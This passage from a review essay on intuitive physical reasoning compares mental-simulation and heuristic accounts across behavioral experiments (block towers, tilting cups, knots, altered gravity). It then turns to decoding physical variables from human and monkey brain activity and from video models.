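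*Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* takes a more favorable view of human judgment, attributing such errors to the demands of the experiments or regarding them as generally consistent with effective interaction with the world. That description doesn't fit people who walk past a target and miss it. Vicovaro instead explains many of the errors by a heuristic that extends everyday experience too far. For example, the idea that a push gives an object a limited supply of motion usually works because friction slows pushed objects until they stop.

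### Lost blocks, reversed events and impossible odds

In 2021, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues set out three commitments of simulation theory, each accompanied by an experiment. Unlike the curved-tube experiments, these were designed to test the theory. The figures below are from an earlier report of this work, *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019).

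The first commitment is object persistence. A simulator has to keep every interacting object in the scene throughout. If it lost a table leg halfway through, the simulated table would fall over. To test this, the researchers showed 100 people an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and asked which picture showed the result. Three of the pictures were impossible, for instance because a block was missing or had changed color. Someone who had simulated the collapse should have easily noticed the mismatch.

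People averaged 6.3 correct answers out of 14, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. Their success depended heavily on what was wrong with the impossible pictures.

| What was wrong with the three impossible pictures | Correct answers (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|
| Three blocks missing | 69% |
| Two blocks missing | 68% |
| One block missing | 59% |
| One block a different color | 40% |
| One block too many | 33% |
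| Two colors exchanged throughout | 30% |
| One block a different shape | 19% |

The errors about color are the least damaging to simulation theory, because color doesn't affect how blocks fall. Errors about shape matter more, because shape determines how the blocks hit one another. A defender of the theory could answer that people simulate with crude shapes, as the experiment with notched objects suggested, and so miss the difference between a brick and a plank. The test itself also had a problem, because the standing tower stayed on the screen and anyone could have found a missing block by counting, without imagining a collapse. The poor results therefore show partly that people did not compare the pictures carefully.

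Ludwin-Peery and colleagues doubt that people track every block but can't report the details. That would mean a person can use a simulation to judge whether a tower will fall but can't use the same simulation to judge whether the long red block will stay upright.

The second commitment is temporal consistency. A simulator advances all the objects together, so events should occur in the right order. To predict whether a rolling bottle will get through a closing door, for example, it has to move the bottle and the door by the same amount of time at each step. Sixty people watched the first two seconds of scenes in which two separate processes ran side by side, such as two balls rolling down two series of ramps. They then judged whether the red or the blue object would reach the ground first. The two objects always reached the ground at least two-thirds of a second apart.

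Participants got an average of 4.8 out of 12 right, significantly worse than the 6 expected from guessing. Random errors in a simulation could push the score down toward 6 but not below it, so something must have drawn people toward the wrong answer. The researchers had deliberately made the object that would land second look like the winner, because it was moving faster, had already gone farther or had fewer obstacles ahead. People who use the rule "the one in front wins" would make these mistakes.

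The researchers chose scenes that would mislead people, so the result doesn't show how often people reverse events in everyday life. It also doesn't show that the participants tried to simulate and failed. When asked how they had solved the problems, 35 of the 60 participants described rules or heuristics, and only 8 described simulation or visualization alone. In the experiment with the collapsed towers, 50 of the 100 described rules and 19 described simulation. These reports may be inaccurate, and people who reported different strategies performed about equally well, but the reports fit the view that people have a simulator and don't always use it.

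The third commitment, probabilistic coherence, concerns averaging over several runs. Suppose a ball lands on grass in six runs out of ten, and in four of those six another ball hits it first. The estimated chance of landing on the grass is then 60 percent, and the chance of a hit followed by landing on the grass is 40 percent. The second number can't be larger than the first, because every run that counts toward it also counts toward the first. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

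To look for this fallacy, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed 60 people clips in which a cannonball flew toward a falling pink sphere above a patch of grass with a hole in it. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass and, separately, the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. On average they rated the joint event 7.3 percentage points higher. This time 23 people reported that they had simulated or visualized the scene and 17 that they had used rules. People who said they had simulated made the more extreme errors, so the fallacy is hard to attribute to people who had not tried to simulate.

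### Leaving out the cannonball

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept the finding but not the conclusion. They propose that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. On their account, people sometimes leave out the cannonball when asked about the grass, because that question doesn't mention it, but always include it when asked about the joint event.

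Let H be the event that the cannonball hits the sphere, G the event that the sphere ends up on the grass, and s the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The two judgments are then

P(H and G) = P(H) × P(G if H)

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G if H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(G if not H)] + (1 − s) × P(G if not H)

The part in square brackets is the correct answer, which allows for both a hit and a miss. The last part is the answer of someone who has forgotten the cannonball. An example with invented numbers shows how the fallacy arises. A sphere starts directly above the hole and reaches the grass only if the cannonball hits it. The chance of a hit is 90 percent, and a hit sends the sphere onto the grass 80 percent of the time. Landing on the grass therefore has a probability of 72 percent, and so does the joint event of a hit followed by landing on the grass.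 If people leave out the cannonball 13 percent of the time, their average estimate for the grass falls to about 63 percent, and the joint event seems about 9 points likelier than landing on the grass.

The formula also predicts where the fallacy should disappear. A sphere that starts over the grass will probably land on it with or without the cannonball, so forgetting the cannonball makes little difference. Bass and colleagues tested 60 people on 15 scenes, with five starting positions for the sphere and three paths for the cannonball. Across all the scenes, people rated the joint event 5.9 points lower than the single one, as logic requires, but in the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. With a single value of s, 0.87, the model's predicted differences correlated with people's at 0.91.

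That is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, especially as Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had not reported a pattern across starting positions. It supports the idea that people leave things out, but it is much weaker evidence that they simulate what remains. The model takes its inputs (how likely a hit is, and where the sphere would land with and without one) from people's own ratings rather than from a physics simulation. It would fit equally well if people estimated each of these with a heuristic and forgot the cannonball just as often.

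The model also predicted little or none of the fallacy in some scenes where people committed it. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that other processes probably contribute, such as how strongly an object attracts attention. They also mention that the same critics later found the fallacy in kinds of scene their model doesn't yet cover, including block towers and a ball bouncing off a backboard into a bucket.

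Partial simulation does not obviously explain the other two experiments. In a collapsing tower, every block can affect every other, so a simulator can't leave one out without changing the outcome. Davis and Marcus make a related point using Mary Hegarty's earlier finding that people work through a pulley system piece by piece, following cause and effect from one part to the next. This is impossible for a falling tower, because the forces at one end affect those at the other and keep changing during the collapse. A tower of ten blocks has 60 independent ways to move, since each block can shift in three directions and turn about three axes.

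### Too weak and too strong

Davis and Marcus argue more broadly that simulation is too weak as a theory of human physical reasoning, because people can draw conclusions that a physics engine could reach only very inefficiently or not at all. They also argue that it is too strong, because an engine with the right laws would not make many of the errors that people make.

Davis and colleagues object that a physics engine needs information people may lack, such as the contents of a closed grocery bag. Even with complete information, an engine may do far more work than necessary. Someone who shakes a closed can half full of sand knows that the sand will stay inside without computing the collisions of the grains. Davis and colleagues add that real physics engines are less general than psychologists tend to assume. Most people know how to use the perhaps dozen kinds of cutting tool in an ordinary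 household, from scissors to graters, but programmers find it difficult to model cutting at all. Comparisons of leading engines have found that each gives unreliable results in some areas.

In an experiment by Daniel Schwartz, people judged which of two glasses would have to tilt farther before water poured out. The glasses were the same height and filled to the same level, but one was narrower. The narrow glass has to tilt farther, yet 19 of the 20 people who answered without visualizing the glasses were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better. The experiment supports both the simulation and heuristics accounts, because people can simulate the event with some success but don't always do so when it would help.

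Gizdov and colleagues repeat the usual defense that a mental simulator may be approximate, as engineered ones are. This weakens several of the objections. A simulator with few particles can model liquids and perhaps sand. One that leaves out objects can produce the conjunction fallacy. Uncertainty about positions explains why people misjudge a delicately balanced tower.

Approximation does not answer some other objections. It cannot supply missing information. A person could in principle simulate many possible sets of groceries, but every run would end with the groceries still in the bag, so the simulations would add nothing to a rule about containers. The usual kind of approximation also fails to explain errors that consistently go in one direction, such as the curved path or the reversed order of events. Explaining these errors requires a simulation with wrong physical laws or a separate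 heuristic. Davis and Marcus also note that the engine in the tower experiments was not very approximate. It used accurate mechanics and allowed for errors in the perceived positions of the blocks, but not in their perceived shapes or orientations.

The simulation theory can be hard to refute because it allows simulations to be approximate. In one experiment with a bouncing ball, researchers could match people's answers only after adding a bias toward the center of the screen. According to Davis and colleagues, they had no prior justification for this bias. Bass and colleagues suggest that people expect an object dropped from an airplane to fall straight down because they leave its horizontal speed out of the simulation. This might be true, but one could explain almost any error by choosing what the simulation leaves out.

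An approximation is more credible when researchers fix it in advance and it then predicts something new. For example, the value of the position error σ from the first tower experiment also predicted the direction of fall. A single value for the rate at which people leave out the cannonball fit 15 scenes, which is a milder test. Nobody has yet tested the forgotten airplane speed in a comparable way. Simulation theory as a whole may be too flexible for a single experiment to refute, but specific versions can be refuted. The version in which people always simulate everything, with accurate laws and noise only in what they see, is almost certainly false. The more modest claim that people often run a rough simulation for short events involving a few objects has held up well. It allows for people using simple rules when these save enough effort, as Smith and colleagues propose.

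### One ability or many rules?

The experiments so far compare average answers with models. Differences between individuals are another kind of evidence. For example, *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* found that people who did well on one of its five tasks tended to do well on the others.

The tasks had little in common on the surface. One showed a tower about to topple, while another showed two discs gliding around an arena, one of which vanished for two seconds and reappeared in the right or wrong place. Converted to ordinary correlations, the study's figures for pairs of tasks range from 0.22 to 0.54. For comparison, when the researchers split the tower trials in half at random, people's scores on the two halves correlated at about 0.53. Their tower scores correlated almost as strongly, at 0.52, with their scores on judging the weight of a canister from how someone lifted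 it.

The weakest links involved a task in which people watched two bowling balls collide and judged which was heavier. The researchers attribute this to a known perceptual bias in judging weight from collisions, which varies from person to person. They also found that spatial ability and working memory did not account for what the tasks had in common. *When it all falls down* likewise concludes that intuitive physics is not simply these abilities at work.

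The researchers don't claim that this pattern shows simulation, since general rules could also produce it. They describe the common ability as a collection of mechanisms that may include simulation, general rules or both. *When it all falls down* uses the term "mental physics engine" for a set of processes that apply simplified physical laws, whether by simulation or by rules. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, which is one reason to look at brain activity as well.

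Simulation in its simplest form is also poorly suited to two of the five tasks, which ask for an object's weight rather than what will happen next. As with the question of which hole a ball came from, a simulator would have to try several possible answers, whereas a rule such as "the slower the lift, the heavier the canister" gives an answer at once.

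## How people handle costly or unfamiliar physical problems

If people simulate some events and apply rules to others, the choice may depend on how much effort the simulation takes. Imagining a cup tilting by 100 degrees should take longer than imagining it tilting by 30, and at some point the effort may stop being worthwhile. Li, Ma and colleagues looked for that point in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*.

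### Marbles in a tilting cup

In one experiment, 43 students looked at still pictures of a cup of marbles and estimated how far it would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The cups were shaped like an H, an A or a V. The marbles were circles, triangles or trapezoids in three sizes, and each cup was either full or half full, which gives 54 combinations. The students answered with a slider that ran from 0 to 135 degrees.

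The researchers' simulation turns the cup at a constant speed, shifts every marble slightly at random at each step, and records the angle at which one falls out. It averages this angle over 30 runs. Their rule instead multiplies each of four features (cup shape, marble shape, marble size and filling height) by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights to match the true pouring angles, not the students' answers. Filling height had the largest weight, and marble shape made no significant difference.

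The combined model uses the simulation for short events and the rule for long ones:

J = average of M(S₀, ε) over the runs, if T ≤ θ

J = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + b, if T > θ

J is the judged angle, S₀ is the starting scene, ε stands for the random shifts, and M is the angle at which a run ends. The x's are the four features, the ω's are their weights, and b is a constant. T is the time the simulation would take, and θ is the boundary at which people give up simulating.

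Below about 65 degrees, the students' answers were on average about 8 degrees too high, and above that they were about 10 degrees too low. The simulation reproduced the overestimates well, with a correlation of 0.89, but no choice of noise and speed made it reproduce the underestimates. The rule matched those better, with a correlation of 0.84. The best boundary for the combined model was 68.2 degrees.

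| Model, all 54 conditions | Correlation with the students' answers | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5° |
| Rule only | 0.73 | 12.1° |
| Simulation, then rule beyond the boundary | 0.83 | 10.0° |

The combined model fits best, but its design almost guarantees this. It behaves like the simulation when the boundary is very high and like the rule when the boundary is very low, so with the best boundary it fits at least as well as either. The researchers fitted the boundary to all 54 conditions and did not test it on others.

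A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues used the angle in place of T, which nobody measured. They chose it because people take longer to mentally rotate an object through a larger angle. But the angle at which the simulated cup pours is also, apart from noise, the correct answer, so the experiment can't separate a limit on time from anything else that changes with the size of the answer. The number of marbles might have helped, since every extra marble adds collisions and requires more computation to simulate. The researchers tested it among the factors that might separate overestimates from underestimates, but the angle separated them best.

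The errors could also come from the slider, whose midpoint of 67.5 degrees is almost exactly the fitted boundary. People who are unsure often pull their answers toward the middle of a scale. If a student simulated every cup correctly but then moved each answer a quarter of the way toward the midpoint, a true angle of 40 degrees would become about 47, and one of 100 degrees would become about 92. This would produce errors much like the real ones without the student ever switching to a rule.

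The rule's success with large angles is only weak evidence against this explanation. A linear rule fitted to the true angles makes predictions that vary less than the angles do, so it also tends to underestimate the largest ones. Extending the slider to 180 degrees would be a better test, because a pull toward the middle would move the crossover to about 90 degrees, while a limit on simulation time would leave it near 68. Response times for each cup would also help, because they should stop growing with the angle once people switch.

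### Using both methods on one problem

While the marble model assigns each cup to one method, Sosa and colleagues combine simulation and abstract reasoning in a single model. Their abstract rules are less specialized than a formula for cups. For example, someone may infer that a ball can't pass through a table because both are solid. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman developed the idea further in 2025, and Gizdov and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people may blend simulation with abstraction depending on the state and the task.

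Suppose a ball bounces off two pegs and then enters a long closed pipe that leads to the left-hand bin. A person could simulate the ball's motion until it enters the pipe, then conclude that it will end up on the left. Adding a peg would slow this person down, but making the pipe longer would not. Under the marble model, a long enough pipe would push the event past the boundary, and the person would have to guess the outcome from features of the picture, including the pegs. Blending would also explain why people in the earlier bouncing-ball experiment answered so quickly when every possible path led to the same target.

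Smith and colleagues propose that people combine heuristics and simulation by chaining them into small programs. Someone judging a balance beam might answer "balanced" if the two sides look the same, otherwise compare the weights, and simulate only if that comparison doesn't give an answer. In five experiments with realistic beams, some with blocks of wood, brick and iron, neither rules nor simulation alone could explain people's answers. In this account, the effort of simulating is less of a fixed boundary than in the marble model, because a rule at the start of the chain saves effort on easy problems, however long a simulation would take.

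### One ball at a time

Mental simulation also has limited capacity. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Balaban and Ullman showed participants balls that bounced on a screen and then vanished, and asked them to continue the motion in their heads. Participants did this accurately with one ball, but with two, a model that moves one ball at a time matched their answers better than a model that moves both together. Cues that made the two balls look like a group helped but did not remove the limit. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), the result astonished the researchers because people can follow a handful of visible moving objects.

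This limit is hard to reconcile with the models that fit people's judgments of towers and liquids. The tower model moves ten blocks at once, and the liquid model moves up to about a hundred particles. Perhaps people treat a toppling stack as one group, or simulate only the first block to slip. They may also judge stability with a fast process that has little to do with deliberately imagining motion. The ball experiments don't show which of these possibilities is right, but they make it unlikely that people consciously run anything like the full model.

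The limit may also help explain why people were so bad at judging which of two objects would reach the ground first. Someone who can imagine only one ball moving at a time has to finish one series of ramps, remember how long it took, and then start on the other. That would make the answers unreliable, but it doesn't explain why they were worse than guessing.

People also seem to simplify the objects they simulate. Gizdov and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people responded about 31 milliseconds earlier to collisions with a notched side than with a bulging one. The two videos in each of the 48 pairs differed only in which side faced the collision. Random error in judging the outline would not favor the notched side. In a second task, 50 people saw a shape for one second and, after a two-second blank, saw it again with or without a small added triangle. They missed the triangle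 more often when it was inside a notch. People seem to base their predictions on a shape somewhere between the object's true outline and the outline of a rubber band stretched around it.

To see how such shapes might arise, Gizdov and colleagues trained neural networks to mark which pixels in a picture belong to an object. They then moved the marked shapes at the true speed until the shapes touched. The shapes were too crude to match people's responses after brief training and too exact after long training. Those from a stage in between matched the average human effect, but so did shapes made by simple geometric smoothing. A general-purpose learner can therefore pass through humanlike shapes as it trains, but the mind may not produce them in the same way.

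A simulator that fills in the notches in objects gets their shapes slightly wrong, so it should err in a predictable direction. It should do fine at predicting the flight of a thrown bottle but badly at predicting whether a hook will catch a ring, because that depends on the gap it fills in.

### Which knot is stronger?

Knots are a harder case, although most people tie one every day. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) asked people which of two knots would hold better if someone pulled on the long ends. They used four knots that join two pieces of string, which are, from strongest to weakest, the reef, granny, thief and grief knots. The reef knot, which is part of an ordinary shoelace bow, differs from the thief knot only in where the short ends come out, but it holds far better.

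| What people saw | Number of people | Chose the stronger knot (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49 | 42.1% |
| Computer renderings | 50 | 44.8% |
| Videos of the knots turning | 84 | 49.6% |
| Photographs with diagrams of the strands | 96 | 36.9% |

With the photographs, people chose the reef knot in only 34 percent of the comparisons that included it, and the grief knot in 67 percent. Nobody's choices matched the correct ranking. Difficulty seeing how the strands ran doesn't explain these errors, because in a final experiment another group matched each photograph to one of four diagrams and got 92.5 percent right, where guessing would give 25 percent.

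When people compared photographs of a reef and a granny knot, they picked the same one about nine times out of ten. An overloaded simulator should instead produce answers close to guessing, and a person relying on one would often change their mind on seeing the same pair again. A simulator with wrong settings, such as too little friction between the strands, could be as consistent as people were, but it should also rank the knots the same way however they are presented, because their structure stays the same. People's rankings changed with the presentation. They favored granny and grief knots in both experiments with photographs, but leaned slightly toward thief and grief knots with the renderings.

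People therefore most likely relied on a rule about appearance. Croom and Firestone suggest that people may have gone by how tightly wound a knot looked or whether it had a visible gap, neither of which the experiments controlled for. People may still have used such a rule because rope is too hard to simulate, and rope does take physics engines more computation than blocks. The difficulty can't come from softness alone, though, because people judge cloth, liquids and elastic objects fairly accurately.

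It's also possible that people recognize objects by their detailed outlines but predict motion with simplified shapes. They could then match a knot to its diagram but leave out its crossings when they imagine pulling on it. This is speculation, and the knot experiments don't test it.

### Half and double gravity

Knot tasks pose an unfamiliar question about familiar objects, whereas Dexter, Grandchamp des Raux and Ossmy (2025), in *Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics*, changed the physics. They analyzed answers from 39 younger adults and 40 adults over 65, who looked at still scenes from 23 computer games. Each scene had a tool already in place, and participants predicted whether it would bring a red object into a green area. Each person made 207 predictions under normal, half or double gravity. A label stated the gravity, and after each prediction the scene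 played out to show the result.

On the harder scenes in normal gravity, younger people were right 71 percent of the time and older people 66 percent. Changing gravity had no measurable effect on accuracy and did not widen the gap between the age groups. Dexter and colleagues conclude that older people can still update their expectations about gravity.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because changing gravity should hardly have changed the outcomes. In the earlier example the ball left the table at a fixed speed, so it landed farther away on the Moon. Suppose it now starts from rest and slides down a frictionless ramp of height H before leaving a table of height h. Its speed at the edge is √(2gH) and the fall lasts √(2h/g) seconds, so it lands at a distance of

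√(2gH) × √(2h/g) = 2√(Hh)

How far away the ball lands doesn't depend on gravity. With a ramp 0.8 m high and a table 1.25 m high, it lands 2 m away on both the Earth and the Moon, though it moves more slowly on the Moon.

In ideal mechanics the same holds for a whole scene of falling, colliding and rubbing objects, provided that everything starts at rest and there is no air resistance. Everything in the games started at rest. A game's physics engine is only approximate, so a few results may have changed after many collisions, but a simulator fixed at Earth's gravity would have given the right answer almost every time. The virtual soccer ball was a better test because it was already in flight, so its path depended on gravity.

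The study does show that the label did not mislead people. Someone who used a rule such as "things fly farther in low gravity" would have done worse in the altered scenes, and there is no sign that people did worse there.

The errors in the games look more like overload. Both age groups did worst in the clearing games, where something had to move out of the way first, which requires predicting several motions in turn. Accuracy in these games was about 6 or 7 percentage points lower than in games about launching or supporting an object. The comparison between age groups fits this explanation less well. Older people did worse than younger people in the clearing games, as expected, but they also did worse in the supporting games, which should have been the easiest, and they did not do reliably worse in the launching games. The evidence for an overall age difference is also weaker than reported.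 The study gives a p-value of 0.043, but its test statistic, F(1, 77) = 3.57, corresponds to about 0.06.

### When the situation is new

People in these experiments could use what they already knew about marbles or gravity. Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, instead gave people environments they first had to learn to predict. People could do this by learning which visible features go with which outcome, or by building a model of what causes what. In three experiments, people's predictions about new situations fitted a causal model better than a mapping from features to outcomes. The causal models were also selective. People misremembered details that had not mattered for their task, and were unsure what would happen when those details began to matter.

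People can also fail without using a heuristic. If someone has only ever seen balls roll off tables of one height, their causal model may leave height out, and they will have little idea what happens at a higher table. But being unsure is better than being confidently wrong, because a person who knows that their model may be missing something can look for more information. Someone who applies the rule "half the speed" gets an answer with no sign that it might be wrong.

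A mixed account also has to say how people choose a method for a problem they have never seen. Smith and colleagues assume that people favor the strategy S with the highest expected value for the problems P they expect to meet:

VoC(S, P) = E[U(S, P) − C(S, P)]

VoC stands for value of computation, U is how useful the answer is, C is the amount subtracted for the time and effort of getting it, and E is the average over the ways the strategy might turn out. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A rule that is right 80 percent of the time, with a C of 0.05, has a VoC of 0.75. A simulation that is right 90 percent of the time, with a C of 0.25, has a VoC of 0.65, so the less accurate rule is the better choice.

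Now suppose that in a new situation the rule is right only 30 percent of the time and the simulation 80 percent. Their values become 0.25 and 0.55, so the person should simulate. But people choose based on how well they expect each method to work, and they may not notice that the rule has become less reliable. When Smith and colleagues changed which balance beams people could expect to see, people adjusted their mix of strategies. People can therefore adapt over a run of problems, but this result doesn't show how they handle the first one.

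If a person simulates a share q of the new problems and uses the rule for the rest, their accuracy is

q × (accuracy of simulation) + (1 − q) × (accuracy of rule)

With q at one half, the person in the example gets 55 percent right. Someone who always uses a simulator that is right only 60 percent of the time does better. People with a good simulator can therefore score low in an unfamiliar situation because they didn't use it. One way to check is to tell them to simulate, which worked for the tilted glasses of water. A comparable test for knots would be to ask people to picture the strands sliding as the rope tightens. If they still chose the grief knot, the problem would probably be in the simulator as well as in the choice of strategy.

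## Decoding physical variables from brains and video models

When someone picks the weaker of two knots, the answer alone doesn't show whether they used a rule or simulated the knots badly. Researchers have therefore looked for physical variables in the activity of brains and neural networks. If a system simulates a rolling ball, its activity should encode the ball's position and velocity, and these values should change as the simulated ball moves.

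### How a probe works

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity. To test whether a video model represents the speed of a ball, a researcher shows it a few hundred clips with known speeds and records the activity in one layer, which is one stage of the network's computation. The network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight and adds up the results:

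ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here ŷ is the estimated speed and the h's are the activities of the layer's d units. Training adjusts the w's and b until the estimates fit the known speeds. The researcher then scores the probe on clips that it was not trained on. For a quantity such as speed, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average speed scores about 0. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

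A high score shows that the information is present and that this kind of probe can read it. The pixels of the clip already contain the ball's speed, so the form of the information matters more than its presence. Suppose a quantity equals the product of two units' activities, so that activities of 1 and 1 represent 1, 1 and 5 in either order represent 5, and 5 and 5 represent 25. A weighted sum plus a constant that fits the first three cases gives 9 for the last, so a linear probe would do badly even though the information is all there. A larger probe could learn to multiply, but then it would be unclear how much of the computation the network had done. A high score from any probe also doesn't show that the network itself uses the information.

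### Unstable objects and unstable people

Brain researchers use similar methods. For *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019) scanned people's brains while they watched videos that revealed how heavy objects were. The researchers could decode mass from regions already associated with physical reasoning, even when the scenario, material and friction changed.

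Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, did the same for stability. Thirteen people looked at photographs of objects and people in stable or unstable positions, and of people near harmless or dangerous animals. Their only task was to notice when a picture repeated. The researchers first located each person's "physics network", the parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that respond more when someone judges where a block tower will fall than when they judge its colors. Then they compared the patterns of activity that the pictures produced in these regions. If the regions represent stability in general, the pattern for an unstable object should resemble the pattern for an unstable person more than the pattern for a stable person.

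The brain activity patterns that distinguished stable from unstable scenes carried over between pictures of objects and pictures of people. They did not carry over to the animal pictures, so they probably don't represent danger. In the part of the visual system that recognizes objects, patterns distinguished stable from unstable scenes only within each kind of picture. The same was true of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. A linear classifier trained on the network's activity was right for 75 percent of the pictures of objects and 71 percent of those of people, but it performed near chance when trained on one kind and tested on the other.

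This is good evidence that the brain represents stability in a fairly abstract way, but someone could judge stability with a broad rule, for example that a thing falls if its center of mass isn't above its support. That rule would apply to people as well as objects. The comparison with ResNet-50 doesn't exclude such a rule either, because that network had no training in judging stability. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many natural pictures of stable and unstable scenes might learn a general representation.

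The physics network also responded more strongly to unstable scenes. This would be expected if it simulates what happens next, because there is more to simulate when something will fall. Greater attention could also explain the response, since people in a separate task rated the unstable scenes as more interesting. But they also rated the dangerous animals as more interesting than the harmless ones, and the dangerous animals didn't increase the response. The effect of instability was small, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04, and the pandemic had cut the experiment short.

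### Predicting a collision

A stronger test is whether the brain represents an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a collision. *Unlike Brains, Pre-trained CNNs do not Encode Current or Predicted Object Contact* (Pramod, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher, 2024) reported that brains represent both present and predicted contact between objects, while standard image networks represent neither. According to Kean (2025), the brain's representation of contact does not depend on the kind of object or the kind of contact.

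Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, adapted the group's videos and recorded from individual neurons in a paralyzed man with electrodes implanted in his parietal lobe. In 48 short clips, a cylinder rolled toward a bowl or a cube flew toward a mug, and the object either hit or missed. A decoder trained only on the rolling clips could tell hits from misses in the throwing clips 300 milliseconds before contact. When trained on the throwing clips and tested on the rolling ones, it could do so 400 milliseconds before contact.

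The researchers had already sorted the neurons by whether they responded more in physical tasks, such as judging towers, than in control tasks. Decoders trained on rolling or throwing worked on the other only when they used the neurons that responded more in physical tasks. This held even when the researchers used equally small groups of both kinds of neurons. A decoder trained on throws was also right 83 percent of the time on rolling clips in which contact came later, so the neurons' activity did not simply reflect elapsed time.

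These neurons evidently carry a prediction, but a heuristic can also make predictions. By 400 milliseconds before contact, the participant has seen most of the object's path, so the rule "if it is heading straight for the target, it will hit" would work for both rolls and throws. Adding clips in which an object starts off in the wrong direction and bounces into the target could distinguish this rule from simulation. Bougou and colleagues list step-by-step updating as an open question.

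The physics network may also serve functions that aren't specific to physics. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* reports that regions that respond more to moving objects than to social scenes also respond more when people remember many locations in a grid than when they remember few. Keeping track of locations is useful for simulating a scene, but also for applying many rules. But Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025) compared the physics network in 20 people with the regions that respond to demanding tasks of all kinds, and concluded in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain* that the two are separable. Both findings could be true, since two networks can be distinct and still share some functions.

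### A hidden ball

The most direct evidence for simulation comes from monkeys. Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recorded from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys that played a version of the video game Pong. A ball crossed the screen at constant speed, sometimes bouncing once off the top or bottom wall, and disappeared behind a large rectangle for the last 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. The monkeys used a joystick to move a paddle to meet the ball at the far edge. In earlier work on the same game, the monkeys had coped with the hidden ball from the first session and had done just as well on new paths.

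The researchers trained one linear readout, with the same weights at every moment, to estimate the ball's position from the neurons' activity. Across 79 different paths, its estimates correlated with the true horizontal position at 0.97 and with the vertical position at 0.83. It worked about equally well whether the ball was visible or hidden, and it carried over between straight paths and paths with a bounce. The horizontal result is less impressive than it looks because the ball always moved to the right, so its horizontal position largely follows from the time elapsed. However, the correlations stayed above 0.6 when the researchers controlled for time and for the monkeys' eye and hand movements.

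Decoding a hidden ball's position from brain activity shows more than the human studies do. While the ball is hidden, the brain has to supply its position, and the decoded position keeps changing as the real one does, as the intermediate states of a simulation should.

The monkeys may have arrived at their answer another way, though. The researchers could also decode where the ball would end up from about 250 milliseconds after it started moving, while it was still in view. Errors in this early neural estimate were correlated with errors in where the monkeys put the paddle. Perhaps the brain quickly estimates the endpoint and then fills in the path, in which case the intermediate positions would be correct but wouldn't produce the prediction. A straight path is easy to fill in this way. If the ball disappears at height 2 and will arrive at height 8, it is at the average, height 5, halfway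 through. The bounces count somewhat against this explanation, since filling in a bent path takes more than averaging two heights.

The decoder, rather than the brain, may be producing the early estimate of the endpoint. When the researchers decoded the ball's position and velocity and calculated the endpoint from these, they did almost as well as when they decoded the endpoint directly. The neural activity may therefore contain only the ball's current state. Rajalingham and colleagues point out that decoding can't distinguish these possibilities without experiments that change the neural activity. They also averaged the activity over repeated trials of each path, including failures, so the result doesn't show whether the decoded position was wrong on the trials in which a monkey missed.

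Their comparison with artificial networks supports simulation more indirectly. The networks, which carry activity from one moment to the next, came from Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*. Some learned only to intercept the ball, while others also had to report its position, including while it was hidden. The first group intercepted the ball without tracking it in an easily readable form while it was hidden, so the game doesn't require simulation. These networks were also more accurate, missing by 1.7 degrees of visual angle on average, compared with 2.0 to 2.3 degrees for those that also had to report the hidden ball's position. But the activity of the second group resembled the monkeys' more closely. Across all networks, how well the hidden ball's position could be read from a network's activity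 explained about half of the variation in this resemblance (R² = 0.52).

None of the networks showed the early endpoint estimate, so even the best one is an incomplete model of what the monkeys' brains do. In a related comparison, *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, by Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues, found that models trained to predict future states in dynamic scenes matched neural responses best.

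### Possible and impossible videos

With video models, researchers usually start with the simpler question of whether the model's activity distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. They use paired videos to prevent shortcuts. In the IntPhys collection, an impossible clip might show an object vanishing, a cube turning into a cone or a moving object reversing its path. The matching possible clip shows the same scene and differs only at the point where the violation occurs, so color and background can't reveal which clip is impossible.

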